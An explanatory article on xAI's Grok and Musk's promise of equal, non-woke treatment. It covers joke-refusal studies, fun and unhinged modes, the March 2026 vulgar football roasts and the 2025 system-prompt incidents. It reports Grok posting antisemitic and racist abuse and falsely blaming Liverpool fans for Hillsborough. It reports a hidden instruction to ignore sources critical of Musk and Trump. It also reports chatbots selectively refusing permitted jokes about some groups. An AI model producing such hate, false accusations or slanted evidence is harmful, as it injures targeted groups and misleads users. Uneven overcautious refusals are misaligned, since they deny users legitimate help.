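# Elon Musk, xAI's Grok and the promise to treat all groups equally

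## What Musk and xAI promised

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It is available in its own app and on X, the social network Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. From the start, Musk pitched Grok as the alternative to chatbots he considered politically correct. He has since claimed that it values all human lives equally and that no rival does. A chatbot could satisfy either claim without satisfying the other.

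### Training and system prompts

Grok, like ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, a program that predicts which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Its predictions depend on billions of internal numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The model is first trained on a vast quantity of text. For Grok, according to X's help page, this text came from publicly available sources and data sets curated by human reviewers called "AI Tutors". People then grade sample answers, and the parameters are adjusted to favor the kind of answer the graders liked. Speak AI's *#2404*, a machine-made transcript of Musk's October 2025 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, contains a fair lay account of this stage. Musk explained that a model rewarded whenever its pictures show diverse people, and penalized whenever they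 don't, will make every picture diverse.

A system prompt is much easier to change. It consists of plain-language instructions that a developer places before the user's message and expects the chatbot to follow in every reply. If the developer adds a line telling the chatbot to answer in one paragraph, everyone starts getting one-paragraph answers, although the model's parameters haven't changed. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. The effect can be large. The Decoder, reporting on a New York Times analysis, wrote that a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered the same political questions much more neutrally than the public version.

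A strange answer from Grok may come from its training, its system prompt or both, and a user who sees only the answer can't easily tell which. xAI keeps a public repository of its prompts for both the chat assistant and @grok, the account through which Grok replies to posts on X. Anyone can tag that account under a post to ask it a question, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* explains, and the reply appears publicly in the thread. Before answering, Grok can search public X posts and the web. Unless users opt out, X may also pass their public posts and their conversations with Grok to xAI for training.

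### Musk's case against ChatGPT

Musk helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in early 2018. In the days after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, he called it "scary good", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). But by December 16 he was warning in a post that the danger of "training AI to be woke – in other words, lie" was "deadly" (Fortune, 2023).

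Musk's best-known examples came from two exchanges in early February 2023. The journalist Aaron Sibarium asked ChatGPT whether it would be acceptable to say a racial slur if that would stop an atomic bomb from exploding. ChatGPT answered that using a slur was never acceptable, even in a hypothetical. Sibarium posted the exchange and pointed out that millions of people would die. Musk replied with one word, "Concerning," on February 6, according to AlterNet.

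In the other example, ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes, saying that it did not produce partisan or political content. But *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) reported that its poem about Joe Biden included the phrase "a leader with a heart so true". Musk called this "a serious concern".

The two complaints are different. The bomb answer came from a rule so rigid that ChatGPT put it above millions of lives, but the exchange involved no comparison between groups, and a chatbot that refused slurs against everybody would have given the same answer. The poems show unequal treatment more clearly, because ChatGPT responded differently to the same request when only the name changed, but they are weaker evidence of intent. People at OpenAI told Semafor that its researchers had noticed a category of such "refusals" that should have been answers, which suggests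 a side effect of training more than a policy on Trump. Brookings reproduced the difference in mid-April, but by early May found that ChatGPT would write about Trump too.

### TruthGPT

Musk posted "What we need is TruthGPT" on February 17, 2023, as gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* records. He incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9. In an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News aired on April 17, he said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

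He gave Carlson a safety argument as well as a political one. NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* quotes him more fully as saying that political correctness is "simply another way of being untruthful". He argued that training a model to be politically correct therefore means training it to deceive, and that deceptive AI is a path to dystopia. But a model that cares about understanding the universe, he said, would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers* gives this last point as the reason TruthGPT might be the best path to safety.

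Musk explained the middle of the argument to Rogan two years later. He said that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had at one point rated misgendering the celebrity Caitlyn Jenner as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that if such a model had great power and a rule that nobody may be misgendered, it could satisfy the rule by eliminating all humans, since nobody would be left to misgender anyone. This is a reasonable worry about absolute rules, and the bomb question raised it too. But it applies to absolute rules of any political colour, so it does little to show that woke rules are especially dangerous. The step about curiosity is weaker. People find plenty of things interesting without sparing them, and a model that protected humans because they were interesting might well find some humans more interesting than others.

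Several researchers doubted at the time that Musk was the person to define neutrality. "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me,'" said Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, one of five people interviewed in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'* (Zahn, 2023). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, agreed with Musk that unreliable and untruthful models are a safety risk but thought it a mistake to tie that problem to political correctness. Other comments were more sympathetic to the complaint. Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University traced it to the view that most of the training text leans left. Her colleague Ruslan Salakhutdinov said that a product with millions of users needs safeguards, and that how to make them fair or neutral is partly up to the designers' judgment. If Salakhutdinov is right, Musk's company would have to make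 such judgments for its own product.

### What the launch post says

xAI introduced Grok on November 3, 2023, after what it described as two months of training. The model for its personality was *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction novel. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) advertises an assistant with "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", asks people who hate humour not to use it, and offers answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Further down, among the company's aims, comes a sentence on the importance of tools that are useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views".

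That sentence is the closest the post comes to equality, but it does not literally promise equal treatment of every group. It concerns the people who use Grok, and the post makes no commitment about the people Grok's answers describe. A chatbot could be useful to customers of every party and religion and still joke about only some of those groups, or present rumours as true about only some of them.

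Later statements come closer to promising equal treatment, though each covers only part of it. According to X's help page, one purpose of training on user data is for Grok to remain "politically unbiased" and provide "balanced answers", which is a promise about politics. In 2024 Musk attacked Gemini's image generator. As he retold it to Rogan, Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as a group of diverse women and the pope as a woman, and he objected that the pictures were factually false. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, considers the episode embarrassing for Google but adds that the company was apparently trying to avoid the opposite skew, in which a request for pictures of lawyers returns only men.

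Musk came closest to literally claiming equal treatment also in the Rogan interview. He complained that other AI models were slanted against white people and cited an unnamed researcher's tests of how various models weigh the lives of people of different races and countries. "The only AI that actually weighed human lives equally was Grok," he said. According to him, ChatGPT had valued a white man from Germany at a twentieth of a black man from Nigeria. Musk was boasting about a test result, which did not commit xAI to anything about the next version of Grok. How a model chooses between lives is also weak evidence of how it treats groups in its jokes or factual claims.

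### "Non-woke" in 2026

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). xAI kept making the same pitch for Grok after the sale, as it had after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. When xAI began rolling out a test version of Grok 4.20, a spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence" and said that the "woke mind virus" had lobotomized every other major model.

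The evidence on offer was a set of screenshots, which Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes. Musk and others had put blunt questions to four chatbots:

| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Yes | Complex |
| Is Trump racist? | No | No yes-or-no answer | No yes-or-no answer | No yes-or-no answer |
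| Was Trump right to authorize the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Too nuanced | Too nuanced |

Musk commented on the first that Grok alone "doesn't equivocate". Grok did give a flat answer to all three questions, but it was alone in doing so only on the second. ChatGPT and Claude both settled on "yes" about stolen land, and ChatGPT answered "no" on Iran. All three of Grok's answers also suit the American right, and Musk and users who shared his view of the rivals circulated them. Nobody in Miller's account asked the matching questions, such as whether some prominent Democrat is racist, or whether a Democratic president was right to order some earlier strike. Without such pairs, a flat "No" shows that Grok will take a position, but not whether it would judge the other side by the same standard. Another problem is that facts alone can't settle the Iran question, which calls for a judgment on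 policy.

OpenAI told Miller that, by its own measurement, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. Miller quotes no figure from xAI. The article also mentions two outside rankings, both older than Grok 4.20, that cast some doubt on the word "only". Dartmouth College's Polarization Research Lab ranked Gemini as the least political chatbot, and a Manhattan Institute report from early 2025 ranked Grok a close second to Gemini.

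Commercial concerns have since complicated the slogan. When SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, it listed Grok's more irreverent settings, including an "Unhinged" voice mode, among the risk factors, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk announced in October that Grok Bot would use a model from Anthropic, one of the rivals that xAI had in March described as lobotomized. He said Grok Bot would use whatever was most likely to give the best outcome. He may no longer think Claude is so damaged, or he may care less about wokeness in some tasks than in others.

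### Three readings of equal treatment

Musk's complaints and boasts suggest three things that a promise to treat all groups equally might mean.

*Equal willingness* means giving the same kind of response to the same request, whichever group it names. If a user asks for a rude limerick about Norwegians and then one about Nigerians, the chatbot may write both or decline both. It may not have a group-specific protection, which is a rule or trained habit that makes it more cautious about jokes or negative statements on some groups than on others. The poems about Trump and Biden failed the test of equal willingness, if one extends it from groups to politicians.

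*Equal candour* means applying the same standard of evidence to factual claims about every group and public figure, and it is the reading that best fits the name TruthGPT. If two mayors from opposing parties both boast that they cut crime by half, but police records in both cities show that it fell by a tenth, the chatbot should say equally plainly that each mayor is exaggerating.

*Equal weight* means valuing the lives and interests of members of every group the same when forced to choose between them. Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two sinking ferries, one carrying ten Finns and the other ten Peruvians. Over many repetitions, the chatbot should show no preference. An *exchange rate* is the number of lives in one group that the chatbot's forced choices imply it would trade for one life in another. If it would sacrifice twenty Finns to save one Peruvian, its exchange rate is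 twenty to one. Musk's remark about the German and the Nigerian was a claim about an exchange rate.

A chatbot can satisfy the first reading, equal willingness, without satisfying the second, equal candour. Suppose a user asks for a paragraph on crime among immigrants from one country, then for the same about another. The chatbot writes both without hesitation, but it bases the first on court statistics and the second on a rumour from a viral post, which it repeats in the same confident tone. The second group would have been better off if the chatbot had refused both requests.

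## Jokes and insults about any group on request

Equal willingness is the closest of the three readings to what xAI advertised at launch, a chatbot that would answer where others refused. It is also the easiest to check, by asking for jokes about one group after another. When people tried this with ChatGPT in 2023, it joked about some groups and refused to joke about others.

### ChatGPT's uneven jokes

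Jerry Coyne, an emeritus professor of ecology at the University of Chicago, asked ChatGPT for jokes about several religious groups. The College Fix's *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won’t produce jokes about Muslims* reports that ChatGPT joked about Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists, but refused to joke about Mormons, or about Muslims however he phrased the request. The College Fix then asked for jokes about men and women. ChatGPT told one about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, but answered the request about women only with advice on respectful language.

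So Musk's side was right that ChatGPT had group-specific protections. It is less clear that these protections followed a political plan, since a left-wing ranking of groups would be unlikely to put Mormons above Hindus. Coyne blamed the text ChatGPT was trained on, and guessed that it had somehow learned that any joke about Muslims might offend. Itamar Golan, who runs the cybersecurity company Prompt Security, gave a similar explanation in Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine*.

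Ynetnews also compared two versions of ChatGPT. The paid version, which ran on the newer GPT-4, joked about Jews (sometimes with an antisemitic stereotype about money) but not about Muslims. The free version, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, refused to joke about either group. According to Golan, OpenAI had made GPT-4 less cautious because users complained that its predecessor was too woke. If he is right, that change made ChatGPT treat Jews and Muslims less equally.

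An Israeli user later gave similar requests to several chatbots, and the public broadcaster Kan reported the results. According to Israel National News's account of that report, ChatGPT joked about Jews but not Muslims. Google's Gemini refused a joke about Jews, told two about Israelis and refused one about a Palestinian. Grok would joke about every religion, while Microsoft's Copilot would not joke about any.

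Grok and Copilot both passed the test of equal willingness because neither favoured one religion over another. Grok complied with the requests, and Copilot refused them. The test doesn't measure which chatbot is better. Someone who wants jokes will prefer Grok, though someone who doesn't want to be joked about may prefer Copilot.

All of these tests were informal. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time, and one joke and one refusal are very little evidence that it treats two groups differently. Some commenters on the Israeli comparison said that ChatGPT had refused them jokes about any religion, and others got inconsistent answers. Anthropic's Claude first behaved like ChatGPT, then refused a second joke about Jews after the user confronted it.

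### Tests with thousands of requests

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, put 12,320 requests to each of five models, including the July 2025 version of Grok 4. They wrote 80 templates, half of them friendly and half openly malicious, and filled in 33 identities, such as Hindus and janitors. Most requests named both a speaker and a target, such as a joke in which a wealthy person mocks a poor one. The researchers then swapped the two roles and measured the gap in refusal rates. A model that refused 70% of the jokes by wealthy people about poor people, and 30% of the jokes in the other direction, would have a gap of 40 percentage points. GPT-4o classified which replies were refusals, and its labels matched a human checker's on 97% of a sample.

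The table gives the gaps for six pairs. In general, the models refused more often when the first group was joking about the second.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied, physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight, gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
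| Male, female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist, Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| White, Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

This is good evidence for Musk's pitch. Only Grok's gaps for disability and race were larger than chance would easily explain. But the race gap was 25 points, larger than Claude's, which means that Grok refused at least a quarter of the jokes by white speakers about Black people. It refused such jokes just as often when the request named no speaker. Grok 4 therefore had a group-specific protection, which probably came from training, because Kim and colleagues replaced xAI's system prompt with a single line telling each model to be a helpful assistant.

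Kim and colleagues want a chatbot to refuse malicious jokes in both directions and write harmless ones in both. A small gap isn't enough to meet that standard, since a chatbot that wrote every malicious joke would also have a gap of zero.

They found that Grok treated groups much less equally when it judged jokes than when it wrote them. In a second experiment, they described one person telling another a joke and asked each model whether the teller meant well or ill. Sometimes the joke was about a third group, as when a white person tells a Black person a joke about Chinese people. All five models judged a white teller malicious more often than a Black teller of the same joke, and the gap was widest for Grok (here a faster version of Grok 4).

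ChatGPT's pattern had also changed since 2023. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though not Grok, with 800 harmful requests about each of 41 groups. All three models refused requests about Jews or Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. They refused requests about atheists and Christians only slightly more often than those about Taoists. For GPT-4o, they found no significant difference between men and women. These were requests for hateful or demeaning text, so the results don't show that GPT-4o would have told Coyne a mild joke about Muslims. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies with newer ones.

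### Fun mode and unhinged mode

Early users of Grok could use a switch to turn on fun mode, which made its answers joking and "edgy". xAI removed the switch in December 2024, although users could still get the same effect by typing "activate fun mode".

A month before Grok's "fun mode" switch disappeared, researchers at Queensland University of Technology tested how the mode affected its answers about conspiracy theories. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) posed as a casually curious person who had heard a rumour and put the same questions to seven chatbot set-ups: two versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini with fun mode off and on. Five of the nine theories were old, such as the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, and four were new, such as the claim that Democrats had steered Hurricane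 Milton. Some questions were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The researchers coded every answer by hand for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts or presented it as a serious alternative to the established account.

With fun mode off, Grok often corrected the theory and pointed to reliable sources, but it also tended to give both sides. With fun mode on, it gave both sides more consistently, made light of the subject and often directed the user to conspiracist material. When the researchers asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Grok compared the question to asking whether anyone reads the terms and conditions, then said there was "evidence of smoke", though perhaps only from burning toast.

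The toast is a joke, but the smoke is an unsupported factual claim. A comedian could have made fun of the rumour and still answered no. Fun mode seems to have made that answer less likely, perhaps because a plain correction would spoil the teasing. But the joking tone can't be the whole explanation, because Grok also gave both sides without it. The study covers only one month and a model that xAI has long since replaced.

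Fun mode wasn't equally irreverent about everyone. Even in fun mode, Grok didn't give both sides when a question suggested that Israel had been involved in the September 11 attacks. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that AI companies take particular care to keep their chatbots from looking racist. If that happened here, protecting a particular group made Grok more accurate. To be equally candid, Grok would have had to be just as firm about the rumour that Trump had rigged the election.

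Musk had meanwhile promised a ruder "unhinged mode", which he first mentioned in April 2024 and xAI described on its website in January 2025. Its answers would be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", much like those of "an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning the craft", according to TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an ‘Unhinged Mode’* (2025). TechCrunch couldn't yet find the mode in Grok, but xAI later offered it as a voice setting.

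B&T, an Australian trade magazine, worried that an AI would struggle with the comic convention of "punching up", which means mocking the powerful and sparing the vulnerable. The joke tests suggest that most chatbots overapply this convention. The four Grok rivals that Kim and colleagues tested refused a software engineer's jokes about janitors 52% of the time on average, but a janitor's jokes about software engineers only 22% of the time. Punching up protects some groups more than others, so a comic who follows it can't also promise to insult everyone equally.

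### The vulgar roasts of March 2026

In early March 2026, users of X started asking @grok for "vulgar" comments and telling it not to hold back. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* describes public replies containing profanity and racist abuse aimed at Islam and Hinduism.

Other users asked for insults about football clubs. In one reply, Grok blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a stadium crush that killed 97 fans. The police had originally blamed the supporters too. Families campaigned against that account for decades, and in 2016 new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed and cleared the fans of blame. Grok also made vulgar comments about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. In reply to an account with Celtic branding, it blamed Rangers,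 Celtic's Glasgow rival, for the 1971 disaster at Rangers' own stadium.

The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It said the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content and requires them to prevent illegal content, including hatred. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking that law. X deleted the posts Sky News flagged, but Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* found others still visible on March 9.

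That day an X executive, Wifredo Fernández, was giving evidence to MPs about disinformation. *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), the Foreign Affairs Committee's official transcript, records him describing X as a global town square and "sometimes the local pub", with plenty of banter. But when the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, brought up Hillsborough, he didn't defend Grok's posts as banter. He said there had been "some unacceptable generated responses", that X had acted on them under its policies, and that its engineers were working to prevent a repeat. He did not say which policy the posts had broken. X therefore accepted that Grok should refuse some insults, but left unclear whether the limit depended on the group, the language or the false claim. Musk posted "Only Grok speaks the truth" that weekend.

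Musk also restricted @grok to paying users in 2026. Futurism's *Chopping Grok* suggests that he may have wanted to save money or rein in the chatbot. The restriction doesn't change whom paying users can ask it to insult.

### Does it matter that users asked?

When people on X objected, Grok generated replies defending its output. Those replies don't commit xAI to anything, but people make the same arguments.

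One of Grok's defences was that its post about Liverpool fans wasn't hate speech under UK law, because that law protects characteristics such as race and religion, and football fans "aren't protected". This is an odd argument for a supposedly non-woke chatbot, since it depends on some groups having a protection that others lack. It also doesn't excuse the abuse of Islam and Hinduism, because Grok itself named religion as protected.

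Grok also argued that it had merely given an exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter. The user did choose the target. JOE (2026) quotes a request that named Liverpool, its fans, and the Hillsborough and Heysel stadium disasters. Nobody has shown that Grok would have refused the same request about a different club.

But a chatbot that is equally willing to insult every group can still insult some groups more than others, because users don't make the same number of requests about each. Suppose that a hundred people ask for an insult, ninety about Muslims and ten about Methodists. If the chatbot grants every request, it favours neither group, but Muslims get nine times as many insults. If it refuses every request, neither group gets any. Grok passes the joke test by granting requests, so its users determine how many insults each group gets, which Copilot prevents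 by refusing. This matters more for @grok than for a private chat, because the people it insults can see the reply. But refusing every request also denies help to a Hindu comedian who wants to write a harmless joke about her family's wedding.

Grok may not have been equally willing to insult every group that weekend. Sky News saw some requests for vulgar comments go unanswered, and none of the reports describes anyone sending the same request about a series of religions. The known replies show only that Grok would abuse at least two religions.

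The request for banter is a still weaker excuse for the claim about Hillsborough. Readers will recognise a line about Liverpool fans singing like a blocked drain as a joke, but some may well believe that the fans caused 97 deaths, because the police once said the same. Swearing doesn't turn that accusation into a joke. The request that JOE quotes also didn't ask Grok to say who was to blame.

Ilsley's *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts* describes another case, in which a user asked for a vulgar roast of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota and called him his brother's killer in the request. The two brothers had died together in a car crash. A chatbot could agree to insult any footballer, alive or dead, without repeating that accusation. It could do this without a special rule for Liverpool players if it checked accusations before repeating them.

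## System prompts and the antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI shapes how Grok tends to answer through its training and its system prompt, and in 2025 the company used both to make Grok less "woke". Between February and July, xAI also had to explain three times why Grok had behaved in a way the company said it never intended.

### What xAI asked its tutors to look for

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described internal documents written for xAI's tutors, the human reviewers who help train Grok. In one document, xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample questions used in training included whether it is possible to be racist against white people, and whether it is OK to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Musk later used the second question with Rogan to show what was wrong with ChatGPT and Gemini.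 If Grok does better on it, one reason may be that xAI had used the question in training.

*Grok AI*, a Pratt Perspective newsletter that summarised the investigation, reports that tutors learned the correct answer to whether white people can be targets of racism was "a hard yes". That fits equal candour, since anyone can be a target of racism. The documents also listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias", which Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. According to CBS News, Grok was also not supposed to impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

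These last two rules are sensible for a chatbot that is supposed to be candid. But if tutors look harder for one kind of slant than for the opposite kind, they will correct the first more often. One worker thought xAI was "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

### Two changes that xAI disowned

Later that month, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, whom Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, identifies as xAI's chief engineer, blamed a new colleague from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why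 does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

This was a plain breach of equal candour, because Grok had to ignore evidence against two men that it could have used against anyone else. Reversing the change may not have fully undone its effect. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspects that xAI had other ways of steering Grok, such as further training. When someone asked xAI to be more open about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

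On May 14, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else, such as a picture of a dog or a baseball pitcher's pay. Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim that white South African farmers face a genocide. Czopek notes there is no evidence of state-sponsored killings of white farmers. In its reply about the pitcher, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

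In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the same modification, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. The evidence for that wording is Grok's own description of its prompt, and chatbots are unreliable when describing their prompts. But the idea is plausible, because even the regular prompt that xAI published afterwards described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. By May 21 Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

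xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

### July 4 to July 12

Musk was still unhappy with Grok in June. After Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". On June 21 he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training Grok. The replies Czopek collected included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. It isn't known whether xAI used any of them.

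On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The published system prompt changed soon afterwards. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the change to Sunday, while Hansen of CivAI dates it to Monday in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). The new lines included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated.

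At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI updated part of the code behind @grok. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

The worst posts date from that Tuesday, July 8. A troll account in the name of Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named Steinberg and added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok claimed that people with such surnames keep turning up in anti-white activism. Grok had probably misidentified the woman, since NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot.

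Another user asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Adolf Hitler and, in a further reply, recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and wrote violent rape stories at users' request. Maginative (2025) also mentions insults about Polish politicians and Turkey's president. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

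xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day. By the afternoon @grok had stopped replying in text and was posting only images, and then it stopped posting those too. That evening the account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and launched Grok 4 that night. On July 12 xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and published its explanation.

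### Three old instructions

According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the July 7 update had accidentally given @grok a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. To find out which of them did the damage, xAI ran ablations. In an ablation, engineers remove one line, give the chatbot the same posts again and see whether the offensive replies stop. xAI blamed three lines:

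- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat what the post already contains.

None of these lines mentions Jews or any other group, but together they can turn one hostile post into many. Suppose someone sneers at a Jewish surname and tags @grok. The second line favours a reply that sneers too. The third makes Grok less likely to merely repeat the insult, so the reply has to add something, and the most engaging addition may be nastier. The first makes a restrained reply less likely. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next person tags the account, Grok has both the original post and its own hostile reply to match.

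xAI described the same effect more briefly. The lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, "including any hate speech", when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Attention probably made things worse. NPR reports that far-right figures noticed the posts with delight and that neo-Nazi accounts then goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

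A rule to match the tone of a thread lets users determine how much abuse each group gets, as they do when Grok writes insults on request. The rule still sounds neutral, because Grok would also be polite in a polite thread.

### How well the explanation holds up

The first problem is that some antisemitic replies came before the July 7 update. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes one from July 5, in which Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and cited critics who blamed them for progressive content. Ha (2025) reported on the new tendency the next day in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*. According to eWeek, as recently as June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

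So something had probably changed by the weekend of Musk's announcement. The Hollywood replies were much milder than those of July 8, though, and the user had led Grok towards them by asking whether a "particular group" ran Hollywood. The July 7 update may well explain why Grok went from repeating an antisemitic theory to praising Hitler, but it came too late to explain why Grok repeated the theory in the first place.

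*No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a user who found another possible cause. According to the user, a larger prompt change about two days before the worst posts had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. If so, xAI had told Grok to suspect the media while dropping its warnings about posts on X. That would be a poor standard of evidence on any subject, and especially on groups that attract a lot of conspiracy theories.

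Musk's first explanation, that Grok was too compliant, fits the replies that users tried to provoke. Someone who asks which historical figure could deal with a problem involving Jews is hoping for a particular answer. The explanation fits the remark about Steinberg's surname less well, because that user had apparently only asked who was in the screenshot, though thezvi points out that posts to Grok can contain instructions that a screenshot doesn't show. Musk's explanation is also close to xAI's. A chatbot told to match each user's tone will be compliant, but xAI gave it that instruction.

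On July 12, Musk offered a second explanation. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the trained model that receives the system prompt's instructions. In its apology, xAI had instead blamed the code that fed instructions to @grok.

There is evidence that both the system prompt and Grok's training contributed. thezvi reports that Grok's private chat app seemed unaffected, which suggests that @grok's particular set-up mattered. But he is also confident that adding the published "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing like this, and he suspects that xAI had also retrained Grok. Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted on Willison's blog, argued that even if a prompt change did unlock the behaviour, the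 fact that it could do so shows that xAI took a looser approach to safety than other developers. Most likely, the instructions triggered the posts and Grok's training failed to prevent them. Giving a rival model the same threads and the three lines blamed for the posts would test this.

Many critics blamed the posts on the published line about politically incorrect claims. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, did too at first. xAI seemed to admit as much by removing the line on the day of the posts, but the next day it released Grok 4 with a prompt that permitted politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. xAI evidently didn't think such a line was dangerous by itself. The line could still have contributed to the posts, because Grok 4 was a different model and the older Grok had received other instructions alongside it.

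Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the wording about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's account could still be true, because the company began publishing prompts only in May, so a line retired earlier would be missing, and the company says a mistake in the code brought the line back. But anyone who checked the public prompts on July 8 would have got the wrong idea of what @grok was following. Outsiders also can't repeat xAI's ablations without the full set of old instructions. Willison wanted xAI to make the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

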